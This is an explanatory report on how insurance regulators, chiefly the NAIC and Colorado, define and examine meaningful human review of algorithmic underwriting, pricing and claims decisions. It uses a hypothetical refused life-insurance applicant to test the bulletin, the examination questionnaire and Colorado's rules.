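# How insurance regulators define meaningful human review of algorithmic decisions

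## Where people enter an insurer's algorithmic decisions

Insurers use algorithms to decide whom to cover, what to charge and which claims to pay. In human review, a person examines an algorithm's output before or after it takes effect. Regulators in the United States and Europe often expect this review, especially for adverse decisions: a refusal, a higher price, reduced cover or a denied claim.

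Regulators agree much less on what the reviewer has to do. American commentators mostly cite a model bulletin from the state insurance regulators and Colorado's rules for life insurers, but neither defines meaningful human review. The more exact tests come from laws on health insurance claims and from data protection law.

### How much insurers use AI

The broadest American figures come from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members are state insurance regulators. It has surveyed insurers one line of business at a time. The NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview last updated in April 2026, reports that 92% of 93 health insurers, 88% of 193 car insurers, 70% of 194 home insurers and 58% of 161 life insurers use AI, plan to use it or plan to explore it.

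Those percentages are less comparable than they look because the car figure dates from 2022 and the health figure from 2025. Humphreys (2025) points out in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* that the definitions also differ. The health and life surveys counted generalized linear models, a family of statistical formulas that insurers have long used, while the car and home surveys left them out. Life insurers came last even though their survey used the wider definition. Exploring AI also falls well short of using it. According to the NAIC's *Life Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, 76 of the 179 life insurers that the states selected in 2023 already used AI.

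The *Report on the Digitalisation of the European Insurance Sector* (2024), by the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), found that 50% of non-life insurers and 24% of life insurers used AI in 2023. In February, EIOPA (2026) published a newer survey of 347 insurers in 25 countries. Nearly two-thirds used generative AI, mostly at the proof-of-concept stage. About 64% of the uses were internal, such as extracting data from medical reports. This matters for human review because an underwriter who reads the extract instead of the report is already relying on an algorithm, even if it recommends nothing.

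### One refused application

In a hypothetical case, a man applies online for life insurance, giving his age, his medical history and the amount of cover he wants. The insurer passes his details to a vendor, which looks him up in external consumer data, such as credit scores and purchasing habits, that supplements or replaces traditional underwriting factors. The vendor computes a score and sends it to the insurer. The score is below the threshold the insurer chose when it bought the vendor's product, so the file goes to an underwriter with a recommendation to refuse the application.

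The underwriter can overrule that recommendation. She knows life insurance well, but nobody has taught her how the vendor builds its score. Her screen shows the score and a one-line reason. She spends 40 seconds on the file and confirms the refusal, as she does in 99 of every 100 such files. The system stores her name, the time and the word "confirmed", and the applicant gets a letter.

At that pace she clears 100 files in about 67 minutes. Her override rate, the share of the algorithm's outputs that she changes, is 1%, so if five of the 100 recommendations were mistakes, she caught at most one. The score may be very good. She may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence shows that it is wrong, which researchers have studied in experiments on reviewers. Or she may have no evidence that would reveal a mistake, if all she sees is a score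 with one line of explanation.

In the NAIC life survey, most companies used external data for pricing and underwriting and did not tell customers which data they used. Most had no process for consumers to dispute a data element. One insurer wrote that any case its software does not settle goes to an underwriter with a recommendation.

The same survey defines an "automated denial" as a refusal without human intervention on that particular application. Under the regulators' conditions, a system that only provides input to a person's decision must be unable to refuse an application by itself. The person must have the ability and responsibility to consider its output and decide independently. Protocols must ensure that each recommendation is "actively reviewed and not adopted by default".

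It is unclear whether the underwriter meets that test. She has the ability and the responsibility, and the software cannot refuse anyone without her, but the definition gives no way to tell whether 40 seconds amounts to active review or adoption by default. The definition is also only part of a survey glossary, which insurers don't have to satisfy. The survey answers suggest that insurers interpreted it differently. Under the heading for decisions that a person makes, they listed 38 models and classified 11 of them as "automation", meaning no human intervention on execution. Some may have meant only that the model calculates its score unaided before a person decides.

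### Four places for a person

Underwriters can review an application *before the decision*, the only point at which a person can stop an adverse decision from reaching the applicant. Many life insurers told the NAIC that they have a person review refusals in particular at this stage. One has people review every potential refusal in full. Another lets its model approve individual applications but sends potential adverse decisions to a person. But a third wrote that software can approve or refuse applications that meet preset criteria. Health insurers show a similar pattern in prior authorization, the insurer's approval of a treatment in advance. For individual policies, Humphreys counts 52 companies that were using, planning to use or exploring AI for approving requests, and 9 for denying them.

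A person can also check *a sample afterwards*. One life insurer puts a random sample of applicants through full underwriting after its model has cleared them for the fast route. Another orders doctors' statements on a random sample of policies. At a third, underwriters review and score more than 1,000 cases a month, and the company uses the results to recalibrate. The insurers that described their samples in any detail mostly sampled approvals, which protects the company from taking on bad risks but leaves out refused applicants. Even a sample of refusals would help a refused applicant only if it included his file and the insurer then reopened it, so later applicants are more likely to benefit.

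*On appeal*, a person reconsiders an automated decision at the request of the person affected, which data protection law calls human intervention. Of 94 life insurers, 74 had a process for contesting an adverse underwriting decision, but only 38 kept a log of how many applicants had done so. An insurer without a log will struggle to show that its appeals work. Appeals also do not help people who do not know that there is something to contest, which is a problem where the insurer has not disclosed the data behind the score.

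Finally, people *govern the model*. They choose the vendor, set the threshold, test the results and decide when to withdraw the system, but they don't open individual applicants' files. A small change to the threshold could alter more outcomes in a month than an underwriter does in a year. One life insurer wrote that people may be involved in its more automated models only at this level, where they review trends and adjust thresholds, and on appeal. In Europe, most respondents to EIOPA's 2023 survey said that management and the executive board were heavily involved in the final approval of high-impact uses.

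Insurers tend to describe all of this as having "a human in the loop." Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) in August that this is the most consistent answer he gets to questions about governance. He hears it mostly in conversation and has not seen much documentation. This is one analyst's impression, but it fits the survey answers, which include "a human is in the loop" and "human can override" without specifying which human or when.

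### Underwriting, pricing and claims

How much a reviewer can add depends on the kind of decision. Underwriting produces one decision per application, so a person can look at each difficult file. She could order medical records or telephone the applicant, though this takes time and money. The insurer can eventually detect mistaken approvals from early claims, but it cannot find out whether a refusal was right because it never learns how long the refused applicant lives.

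Pricing leaves far less room for a person to review individual decisions. A website can quote thousands of prices a day, each within seconds, which is too many for anyone to usefully approve one at a time. A single price is also hard to judge alone because its fairness depends on what the insurer charges everyone else. People therefore work on the pricing formula instead. The life survey sorted models by their influence on decisions: automation, augmentation (the model suggests an answer to a person who decides) and support (the model only supplies information). Insurers classed 5 of 47 models for setting pricing assumptions as automation, compared with 29 of 48 models for underwriting risk classes, the categories that sort applicants by risk. Actuaries mostly still decide the assumptions, but software often assigns applicants to risk classes.

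A claim concerns an event that has already happened, so there are facts to check. A claims handler can compare a repair estimate with photographs of the car, and a doctor can read the patient's record. According to the NAIC, car and home insurers use AI on claims to analyse accident images, estimate the final cost and detect fraud. A reviewer could in principle have more information than the algorithm uses, but the volume of claims makes this harder, since a large health insurer handles millions a year. Claims handling is also more automated than decisions about future treatment. Humphreys puts the share of AI uses in production at 62% for claims adjudication and 29% for prior authorization.

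### What "meaningful" has to cover

Imsirovic offered the NAIC working group a short test for systems that assist a person with something important: does the reviewer have enough information, time and authority to question the result rather than accept it? The refused application shows that this test is incomplete, because it omits the reviewer's competence and does not distinguish the power to change an outcome from evidence that the reviewer uses it. A fuller test has eight questions.

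| Question | In the refused applicant's file |
|---|---|
| Who reviews? | An underwriter at the insurer |
| When? | After the recommendation and before the refusal |
| With what information? | The score and a one-line reason, without the data behind them |
| With how much time? | 40 seconds |
| With what competence? | Knowledge of life insurance, but not of how the vendor builds the score |
| With what authority? | Full power to overrule |
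| With what effect? | She changes 1 recommendation in 100 |
| Leaving what record? | Her name, the time and the word "confirmed" |

The insurer can give good answers on authority and timing, which are the easiest things to write into a policy. Its answers on information and time are poor, so the reviewer may overrule the score but has no grounds for doing so. Effect is harder to judge, because a low override rate could mean either a good algorithm or an inattentive reviewer, and the insurer's record contains no reasons that would help tell which. Imsirovic suggested that a company should be able to produce an example in which a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. This insurer could produce one file in every hundred, which is some evidence that the reviewer's power is real but doesn't show what happened in the other 99.

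### Who makes the rules

In the United States, each state has a commissioner or department that supervises insurers and can inspect their files and treatment of consumers through a market conduct examination. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) brings these officials together and drafts model texts, which are binding only in states that adopt them. The NAIC (2023) drafted its model bulletin on AI for state departments to issue under existing laws on unfair practices. The bulletin lists human involvement in the final decision among five factors that insurers should weigh when they assess risk. State legislatures also pass their own laws, the most specific of which address health claims.

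National supervisors oversee European insurers, and EIOPA writes mainly for those supervisors, to make their practice more consistent. In August 2025 it sent them an opinion on AI. EIOPA (2025) explained on publication that the EU's AI Act treats systems for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance as high-risk, and that the opinion leaves those systems to the Act. The Act would therefore cover the refused applicant's score. For the systems it does cover, EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) holds the insurer responsible even when a vendor built them.

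Data protection authorities are not insurance regulators, but they enforce rules that bind insurers and any other organisation that handles personal data. These rules are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in the EU and its counterpart in the United Kingdom. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions, those in which no person has a real part. An insurance supervisor may treat the underwriter's 40-second review as one control among several, but for a data protection authority that review can determine whether Article 22 applies to the refusal.

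## The NAIC model bulletin and its examination questionnaire

A state insurance department that wanted to question the 40-second refusal would start from laws older than the software. The NAIC's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2023), a model bulletin adopted on 4 December 2023, is a template letter to insurers, with blanks for the state, the commissioner and the local citations, and adds no new statute. A department that issues it reminds insurers that existing law covers the decisions they make with AI, describes the governance it expects and lists the documents it may request.

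### The legal basis and the AIS Program

The bulletin relies on five older model laws. The Unfair Trade Practices Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices, and the Unfair Claims Settlement Practices Act sets standards for investigating and settling claims. A rating law forbids property and casualty rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Another law requires insurers to report on their corporate governance, and the fifth provides the framework for market conduct examinations.

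The NAIC takes from these laws a minimum standard that regulated decisions must not be "inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious, or unfairly discriminatory". Insurers have to meet it whatever tools they use, so the refused applicant's insurer is responsible for the refusal even though a vendor computed the score. But the standard applies to the decision and not to how the insurer reached it, which means a refusal could meet it when software alone made the decision, or fail it after an underwriter had spent an hour on the case.

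The department also expects every insurer to keep a written programme for the responsible use of AI, the AIS Program. Senior managers accountable to the board should run it. It should cover every stage of the business from product design to fraud detection, every phase of a system's life up to its retirement, and systems both bought and built by the insurer. It should include a way to notify consumers that AI is in use. The insurer should keep an inventory of its predictive models, test and retest them, and check for drift, the decline in a model's performance as conditions change.

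In an investigation, the department may ask for the written programme, the policies and training materials behind it, and records of monitoring and audits. For a particular model, it may ask where the data came from, which thresholds the insurer uses and how the insurer tested the results. If a vendor supplied the model, the list extends to the contract and the insurer's checks on the vendor. The list does not mention records of an individual reviewer's work, such as her reasons for confirming a refusal. A department could still demand them, because the list also covers anything else the department considers relevant.

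The NAIC accepts that insurers may show compliance by means other than those the bulletin recommends, and says it does not aim to prescribe specific practices or documents. The bulletin contains no penalty of its own, so a department would presumably have to prove a breach of the underlying laws to punish an insurer. Not all insurers have followed its recommendations. The law firm Fenwick's *Tracking The Evolution Of AI Insurance Regulation In 2025* notes that nearly a third of health insurers in the NAIC's survey did not regularly test their models for bias or discrimination.

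The bulletin also applies only where a state has issued it. *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026* (Mills, 2026), from a technology news site, reports that 23 states and Washington, D.C., had done so by early 2026. That count is now most of a year old, so the current number could be higher.

### Human involvement as a risk factor

Nothing in the bulletin requires a person to review a decision. Apart from a definition of AI that refers to human intelligence, humans come up once, in a passage on how strong an insurer's controls should be. Controls should match the insurer's "own assessment" of the risk to consumers, and the insurer should consider five factors in making it:

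- the nature of the decisions
- the type and degree of potential harm to consumers
- "the extent to which humans are involved in the final decision-making process"
- how well the affected consumer can understand the outcome
- how far the insurer relies on data and models from third parties

The NAIC does not say which way the third factor works. The natural reading is that more human involvement lowers risk and so justifies lighter controls. This is reasonable if the involvement is real. An insurer whose underwriters order medical records and reverse a third of the software's recommendations probably exposes applicants to less risk than one that lets the software decide. But the bulletin has no test to distinguish those underwriters from one who spends 40 seconds on each file and confirms the software's recommendation in 99 of 100 cases. Because a human makes the final decision in both cases,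 both insurers can claim that human involvement lowers their risk.

A nominal reviewer could therefore leave applicants worse off than no reviewer. Suppose a faulty vendor update causes 50 wrongful refusals a month. One insurer has no reviewer, rates its system as high-risk and tests the score every three months, so the fault harms at most 150 applicants before a test detects it. A second insurer rates its system as moderate-risk because an underwriter makes the final decision, and it tests only once a year. She catches one wrongful refusal in five, so up to 480 applicants are wrongly refused cover before a test detects the fault. These numbers are invented, but the bulletin would permit either schedule because it only recommends retesting "as necessary".

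Regulators do have some protection against this. Human involvement is only one of five factors, and the severity of losing life cover should push the second insurer's rating back up. A department can also reject the insurer's assessment during an examination, and the underlying laws apply however the insurer rated its system. All of these protections depend on an examiner checking the insurer's claim that a person decides. The bulletin gives examiners the authority to check this claim but no standard for judging what they find.

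### What changed between July and October 2023

The first public draft had looser wording on humans. The NAIC's *Use of Algorithms, Predictive Models, and Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2023) shows the July text with regulators' October changes. In July, the factor was the extent to which humans are "in-the-loop". The October version replaced that phrase with involvement in the final decision-making process, and the adopted bulletin kept that wording.

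The new phrase is more exact about when the person takes part, but not about what the person has to do. Someone who only adjusts thresholds or hears appeals might count as in the loop, but is harder to describe as involved in the final decision.

The October draft also "expected" insurers to have an AIS Program, which the July draft had only encouraged. This was the main way the text became stricter, but other changes made it more lenient. The July draft called for the board or one of its committees to adopt the programme. In October the NAIC dropped that step and kept only senior management's accountability to the board. It also stopped expecting insurers to require an equivalent programme from their vendors, and asked instead for audit and cooperation terms in contracts "where appropriate and available".

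Under the July draft, insurers were to consider the qualifications of the people responsible for the programme, and examiners could request documents showing those qualifications. The October version dropped both passages. They concerned the people who govern AI systems, not underwriters who open files, but they were the only part of the text that addressed whether a person was qualified for the job. The adopted bulletin still mentions staff training and supervision.

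The July draft also explained why regulators put so much weight on governance. Insurers and regulators often lack reliable demographic data on consumers, so they have trouble testing directly whether a system discriminates and must also rely on internal controls. The October draft removed this explanation but kept the approach. If direct testing is still difficult, weak controls matter more, because there may be no test of outcomes to expose them.

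### The supplement's four exhibits

The bulletin leaves examiners to work out their own questions, so the NAIC's Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group has been drafting a common questionnaire. It was called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool until mid-2026. The NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026) from August uses its present name, the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. The NAIC presented version 5.0 at the end of August.

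Regulators can use the supplement in a market conduct examination or in a review of an insurer's finances. It is optional, and the NAIC's existing examination handbooks take precedence over it. The instructions suggest starting with Exhibit A and going further only if the answers warrant it.

| Exhibit | What the insurer supplies | Closest point to human review |
|---|---|---|
| A | Counts of AI systems and models in each part of the business, and an inventory of models | Counts of models that automate or augment decisions about consumers |
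| B, narrative form | Written answers on the AIS Program, uses of AI, testing and vendors | Question 2b, on whether there is a human in the loop |
| B, checklist form | The document and page where the AIS Program covers each of 16 topics | Training of employees in the use of AI |
| C | Fifteen details about each high-risk model | The label "automate", "augment" or "support" |
| D | The sources of 24 named types of data, from driving behaviour to social media | None |

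Exhibit B comes in two forms, a narrative and a checklist, and only the narrative includes a question about a human in the loop. An examiner who sends the checklist asks whether the AIS Program covers topics such as complaints, privacy and staff training, but not whether anyone reviews the software's decisions.

Exhibit C has a different weakness, which is that it covers high-risk models but lets the insurer set the criteria for high risk. The exhibit's example is a model "making automated decisions" that could lead to an unlawful outcome for a consumer. An insurer could conclude that a model whose recommendations go to an underwriter is not high-risk, and the examiner might then never receive the 15 details about it.

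Version 5.0 could limit this, because regulators want the insurer's risk ratings to show inherent risk, meaning the risk before any controls. If the underwriter is a control, the insurer should leave her out when it rates the model, so her presence cannot lower the rating. The bulletin, though, includes human involvement in the assessment that determines how much control the insurer needs. The NAIC has not said which treatment is right for a person who confirms recommendations. The supplement also defines inherent risk as the risk of "economic loss or inaccurate financial reporting", wording it aligns with a handbook for financial examiners. That definition suits a threat to the insurer's accounts better than a mistaken refusal, which may cost the insurer very little.

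### Automation, augmentation and support

The three labels come from the life insurance survey and keep nearly the same meanings. In the refused applicant's case, the underwriter receives the file with a recommendation to refuse, so the model counts as augmentation. It would count as augmentation whether she overruled half the recommendations or none, because the labels describe how the insurer designed the process and not how the people in it behave.

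The line between augmentation and support also matters because the instructions to Exhibit A treat only models that automate or augment decisions as having a direct consumer impact. Suppose the insurer removes the words "recommend refusal" from the underwriter's screen and leaves the score, which she knows is below the threshold. The insurer could now argue that the model only provides information. The model would then no longer appear in the consumer-impact columns in Exhibit A or be covered by question 2b, although the underwriter would probably decide the same way as before. Examiners could still find it in the model inventory, where the insurer has to describe each model's effect on consumers for the business areas the regulator chose.

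Exhibit A also has a single column for both generative models and agentic models, which pursue a goal over several steps without human input at each step. A tool that drafts letters and one that pays claims could therefore appear in the same count.

### Question 2b and what is missing from it

Question 2b is the supplement's only direct question about human review. It asks insurers to discuss their uses of AI that have a direct consumer impact. Version 5.0 added guidance on what the answer should include:

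- whether there is a human in the loop
- whether there are high volumes of transactions
- how the insurer finds and resolves exceptions or errors
- whether it cut staff when it introduced the system

These items are more useful than only asking whether a human is in the loop, because the answers can be combined. For example, if eight underwriters each work 1,600 hours a year and share 60,000 recommended refusals, they have at most 12.8 minutes per file on average, even if they do nothing else. If the insurer halves the team when it introduces the software, the maximum falls to 6.4 minutes. An examiner who knew the volume and staffing could calculate this without observing any reviews. But under the guidance, insurers only state whether volumes are high and whether there were staff cuts, so they can answer fully without giving the volume or the number of staff.

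Regulators do not ask for more direct measures anywhere in the four exhibits, such as how long reviewers spend on a file, how many files each one handles or how often they override the system. They also do not ask what the reviewer can see, whether she has the authority to overrule the system or whether she records her reasons. They do not request an example of a reviewer changing a result, though AM Best's analyst had told the same working group that a company should be able to produce one. The closest item to a question about competence is the checklist item on training, which covers employees' use of AI in general.

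The refused applicant's insurer could therefore answer question 2b truthfully and without embarrassment. It could say that an underwriter confirms every refusal, volumes are high, a quality team investigates errors that come to its attention, and nobody lost a job. The examiner would have to ask follow-up questions to discover the 40 seconds or the 1% override rate.

She is free to do so. Nathan Houdek, the Wisconsin commissioner who chairs the working group, said in August that each state can change the questions or add its own. The supplement is also a first step before further inquiry, and a questionnaire that asked for everything might collect figures that no department had time to read. Still, insurers will probably prepare for the questions they expect, and states with little AI expertise are the least likely to add the missing ones. Two more questions, on override rates and time per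 file, would barely lengthen Exhibit B. Many insurers could presumably answer them from timestamps in their own systems, though the figures would need interpreting.

### The pilot and the industry's objections

Insurers had opposed parts of the questionnaire well before regulators tested it. The working group circulated a second version on 5 November 2025, with a summary of comments and its responses. In December, it held a half-day session to discuss each part with the industry and edit the text live, according to minutes from the NAIC (2025). Hilton, in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*, reported heavy criticism from trade groups at the time, but the regulators went ahead with the pilot.

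Twelve states joined the pilot: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. It started in March 2026, and regulators planned to run it through September. Some states added the questions to examinations already planned, while others sent them as a separate questionnaire. According to materials for the working group's July meeting (NAIC, 2026), some states had not yet sent any inquiries because they were waiting for their examination schedules. The participating regulators met almost weekly to compare notes, and the NAIC surveyed the companies involved.

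These differences in method limit what the pilot can establish. An insurer that answers during a formal examination knows that the examiner may check its files, whereas a check is less likely after a one-off questionnaire. If the two groups describe their human review differently, regulators will struggle to tell whether their practices differ or one group simply answered more cautiously.

The most detailed industry response came from the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), a trade association whose members hold 93% of the industry's assets. In a July 2026 letter, which the NAIC published with its meeting papers, the ACLI commented on version 4.0, which states used in the pilot. Its main complaint was that the definition of an AI system was broad enough to include fixed formulas and traditional scoring methods, which regulators often review already. It wanted the exhibits to at least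 exclude generalized linear models and similar transparent techniques. It cited an EIOPA analysis that had traced the risks of such models mainly to governance and business practices rather than the type of model.

The regulators did not agree to that exclusion. Version 5.0 gives generalized linear models their own columns in Exhibit A and notes that they too can cause unfair discrimination and need effective governance. A department can then see whether an insurer uses only these simpler models and, if so, decide to end its inquiry there. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* described the pilot's scope as broadening, which may overstate the change. The bulletin had treated machine learning as part of AI since 2023, and the ACLI would have had no reason to seek an exemption for models the questionnaire did not already cover.

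The ACLI's letter does not discuss human review, but the dispute matters for it. The score that the underwriter confirms in 40 seconds could easily come from a generalized linear model. Under the ACLI's proposal, the insurer would not have had to report that score in the exhibits or say whether a person checks it. A simpler model makes a reviewer's job easier because somebody can explain to her which factors lowered the score. That helps the underwriter only if the insurer shows her those factors, and she sees only one line.

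On other points the regulators moved towards the industry:

- The ACLI had objected to the undefined term "AI System Model". Version 5.0 has a definition of "AI Model" instead.
- Two business areas that it wanted removed or narrowed, legal and compliance work and services to insurance agents, are no longer in Exhibit A.
- It had asked for a way to give several states the same answers. The instructions now allow a regulator to accept an earlier submission to another state if it is still current, but do not oblige it to.
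- It had asked for explicit confidentiality. The supplement promises this, within the limits of each state's law.

The ACLI wanted the regulators to abolish Exhibit D, or at least confine it to high-risk systems, because insurers would have to compile a great deal of information by hand. Version 5.0 keeps the exhibit and lets each regulator trim it. The regulators also did not define the "insurance regulatory standards" that determine which decisions count as having a consumer impact, although the ACLI had warned that almost any process in an insurance company could fall under that phrase.

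The confidentiality clause may make insurers more candid about how their reviewers work, but applicants and researchers will not see the answers. Unless the NAIC publishes totals, as it did with its surveys, the public will learn little from the supplement about what human review in insurance consists of.

### Plans for adoption and California's survey

The working group planned to take comments on version 5.0 for 30 days in September, publish version 6.0 in October for another 14 days of comment, and consider version 7.0 for adoption at the NAIC's autumn meeting in mid-November. It is unclear whether it kept to this timetable. The NAIC's *Exposure Document Index*, its list of drafts for public comment, has entries from as late as December 2026 but lists no version of the supplement, not even 5.0, so the absence of later versions is weak evidence of whether they were published. Until a final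 text appears, version 5.0 is the best guide to what examiners will ask, though the working group may have changed question 2b since.

Other NAIC projects could fill some of the gaps. The same index lists a revision of the general standards for market conduct examinations, which reflects 2024 guidance on accelerated underwriting, a faster route to life insurance that relies more on data and algorithms. Comments on the revision were due by 30 November. Those standards could cover more of insurers' actual practice than the supplement does, because they govern how examiners review an insurer's business. In November another working group published a draft framework for companies that sell data and models to insurers. It covers pricing and underwriting in property and casualty insurance, so it would not apply to the vendor that supplied the life applicant's score.

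California, one of the pilot states, has also begun an inquiry. Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) reported in November that the state's insurance department is surveying insurers on how they use and govern AI, what vendors do for them and how AI has affected their operations. Answers are due on 30 December. The department will also hold a public workshop on 15 December, covering human oversight, fairness, privacy and responsibility for vendors' technology. It will use the results to decide whether consumers need further safeguards or insurers need more guidance. Consumer advocates and researchers can take part in the workshop, where they could propose the questions about time, authority and override rates that the supplement lacks.

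## Colorado's rules for life, car and health insurers

Colorado also took part in the pilot, but it already had binding rules on the kind of data used to score the refused applicant. In 2021 the state passed Senate Bill 21-169, which prohibits insurers from using external consumer data, or algorithms and models that rely on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate. According to ThinkAdvisor's *What Colorado's New Data Regulations Could Mean for Insurers, Agents* (2023), the statute requires insurers to test for unfair discrimination, adopt a governance framework and report to the regulator. The statute's definition of unfair discrimination also differs from the historical one.

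Insurers have traditionally treated a price difference as fair if it matches a difference in expected losses. Under the Colorado statute, using data that correlates with race, sex, disability or another protected trait is unfair if the outcome is disproportionately bad for people with that trait and the insurer's losses and costs do not reasonably account for the disparity. A set of refusals can fail this test whether software or people made them.

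The state's Division of Insurance implemented the statute through Regulation 10-1-1, which has applied to life insurers since 14 November 2023. Debevoise & Plimpton's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025) reports that the Division adopted an extension to private car and health insurers on 20 August 2025. The extension took effect that October.

The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* covers only external data and the models that use it. For life insurers, this includes court records and any risk score that a vendor derives from external data, so the regulation covers the refused applicant's score. It probably would not cover a model that used only his application form and medical history, even if that model made the whole decision. The regulation is also narrower than the statute, because it requires insurers' frameworks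 to address only racial discrimination.

### What Section 5 requires

Section 5 of the regulation lists 14 components of a governance framework, 13 of which apply to life and car insurers. The board or one of its committees must oversee the framework, and senior managers must receive regular reports on how the models perform. A cross-functional group must include departments such as legal, underwriting, data science and customer service, so the team that bought a score should not be the only one judging it.

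The insurer must also keep an up-to-date inventory of its external data and models, with their versions, purposes and outputs, and explain any material change. It must document how it selects vendors, and it remains responsible for compliance when a vendor built the model. It must monitor models for drift, test for discrimination and review the whole framework every year.

If the refused applicant lived in Colorado, his insurer would have to meet all 13 requirements for the vendor's score, but nobody would have to open his file. The insurer could still comply if it removed the underwriter and let software refuse every applicant below the threshold. A car insurer could likewise let software set its prices without human review. The requirement closest to the underwriter's work is a training programme for "relevant personnel" on the responsible use of external data and models. An examiner could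 object that the underwriter hasn't been taught how the vendor builds its score, but would have no basis in the regulation for objecting to her 40-second review.

The regulation uses the word "meaningful" once, to describe what the applicant can do. Insurers must have a process for complaints and inquiries about external data, and it must give people the "information necessary to take meaningful action" after an adverse decision. The Division does not define "meaningful action". The refused applicant would at least need to know which data lowered his score to be able to point out that a court record belongs to another man with the same name. This duty requires more than most companies in the NAIC's life survey do.

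The regulation still has two weaknesses. The duty is part of the process for complaints and inquiries, so an insurer could argue that it owes applicants nothing until they ask. And if an applicant gets the record corrected, the regulation does not require a person to reconsider the refusal.

### A clinician who is "ultimately responsible"

The remaining component applies only to health insurers. When an insurer uses external data, or a model that uses such data, in deciding to modify or deny a request for care, a clinician acting for the insurer must be "ultimately responsible" for the decision. This requirement covers requests made before or during treatment.

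Responsibility does not clearly require review. A medical director could be responsible for 10,000 denials a year without reading any of them, just as a newspaper editor is responsible for articles she has not read. The regulation gives some support to a stricter reading because it describes models as informing decisions, which implies that a person makes them. A clinician who has to answer for a wrongful denial also has a reason to review it first, but the strength of that reason depends on the consequences for the clinician, and the regulation names none. Its sanctions are those available under insurance law, such as civil penalties and licence suspension, and they would mainly affect the insurer.

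A newer law suggests that Colorado's legislators distinguish responsibility from review. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* became law in June 2026 and applies from 1 January 2027. It bars health insurers from denying coverage on grounds of medical necessity solely on an AI system's output, "without human review and approval of the denial" by a clinician or other regulated professional. That person must be competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues. Legislators required review and approval rather than reusing the Division's phrase about responsibility. Several other states also require a clinician to take part in such denials.

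The new law also fills gaps in the regulation. For health insurers, the Division's definition of external data excludes medical records, so the clinician duty would not cover a model that denied care based only on the patient's records. The new law does not exclude them. It probably also covers claims for care the patient has already received, because its rule on denials does not depend on when treatment happened. Insurers will have to keep audit logs and tell the state where they use AI in utilization review, the process of deciding whether care is medically necessary. They must also describe their human oversight, including the reviewer's qualifications. But the law does not define "review", so a doctor who approved each denial after 40 seconds might comply.

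### What the state receives

Each year, insurers that use external data send the Division a report of at most ten pages, including an executive summary. The report must address 13 of the 14 components, which leaves about three-quarters of a page for each. It gives the title and qualifications of every person responsible for a requirement, but names are optional. An officer signs the report to attest that the insurer complies, and an insurer that cannot attest must submit a corrective action plan.

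The first of these reports was due from life insurers in December 2024 and from car and health insurers in July 2026. Car and health insurers also had to file a progress report in December 2025, in a format of their choice, according to ResourcePro's *New Colorado Bulletin Clarifies Reporting Rules for Auto & Health Insurers*. Insurers that use no external data only have to attest to that once a year.

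The attestation gives Colorado's framework more force than the NAIC bulletin, since an officer who signs a false one presumably takes a personal risk. Colorado also asks for the qualifications of the people who ensure compliance, while the NAIC dropped qualifications from its draft in October 2023. But the report does not have to include the underwriters who use the score. Even for the clinician requirement, a health insurer could list a compliance manager, because the report identifies whoever makes sure the requirement is met.

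The regulation does not require the report to include figures on individual decisions, such as the number of refusals, the override rate or the number of complaints. An officer of the refused applicant's insurer could therefore sign the report truthfully. The Division can request the documents behind the report, which is probably the only way it would learn how underwriters treat the score. Applicants and researchers are unlikely to see the report or the documents, because the statute's confidentiality provisions apply to the filings.

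### Testing outcomes instead of reviewing decisions

Colorado relies more on checking results than on checking files. Insurers must document their quantitative tests for unfair discrimination, including the methods, assumptions and results, and what they did about any problems. These tests are supposed to follow the Division's requirements, but in September 2025, almost two years after the regulation took effect for life insurers, Debevoise & Plimpton still described the Division's testing guidance as forthcoming. It is unclear whether the Division has issued it since.

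The framework's duty to correct discrimination applies to discrimination that insurers detect through those tests. If testing isn't required, an insurer can have a board committee, an inventory and a signed attestation without having to look for the harm they are meant to prevent. The statute still prohibits unfair discrimination, but someone has to discover the discrimination before it can be corrected.

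Testing outcomes is worthwhile because it can reveal problems that reviewing individual decisions misses. Suppose a life insurer receives 1,000 applications from Black applicants and 1,000 from white applicants of similar age and health, and refuses 12% of the Black applicants and 8% of the white applicants. An underwriter who reads all 200 refusals may find each one defensible, because every file contains a low score and none shows how other applicants fared. Comparing the two refusal rates reveals the gap. If the insurer's underlying refusal rates were equal, a gap this large would occur by chance only about three times in 1,000.

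A test like this costs little per decision and works for prices that a website quotes within seconds. It measures the final result, so it can detect bias from an underwriter as well as from a model. An insurer also cannot pass it just by employing someone to approve the model's decisions without examining them.

However, tests for group disparity miss individual errors. Suppose the vendor attaches another person's court record to 50 of 1,000 Black applicants and 50 of 1,000 white applicants, and the insurer refuses them all. These mistakes add nothing to the difference between the groups, so the insurer could pass the test. An underwriter who compared each record with the application might have noticed that the dates of birth didn't match.

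The tests are also less reliable when there are few applicants. With 200 applicants in each group, chance alone would produce the gap between 12% and 8% nearly one time in five, so a small insurer could discriminate for years before a test gave a clear result. Insurers without reliable data on race would also have to estimate it, perhaps from names and addresses, which introduces more errors. Testing doesn't help people the insurer has already refused unless it reopens their files, and the regulation does not specify whether correcting discrimination includes reopening them.

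Testing is therefore much better than individual review at finding discrimination, but a test for racial disparity provides almost no evidence of whether the insurer had its facts right about a particular person. Insurers could also measure that by having underwriters make new decisions on a random sample of refused applications, without seeing the score, and counting how many they would have approved. Colorado requires insurers to monitor how their models perform, but does not require this check.

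### The general AI law and its replacement

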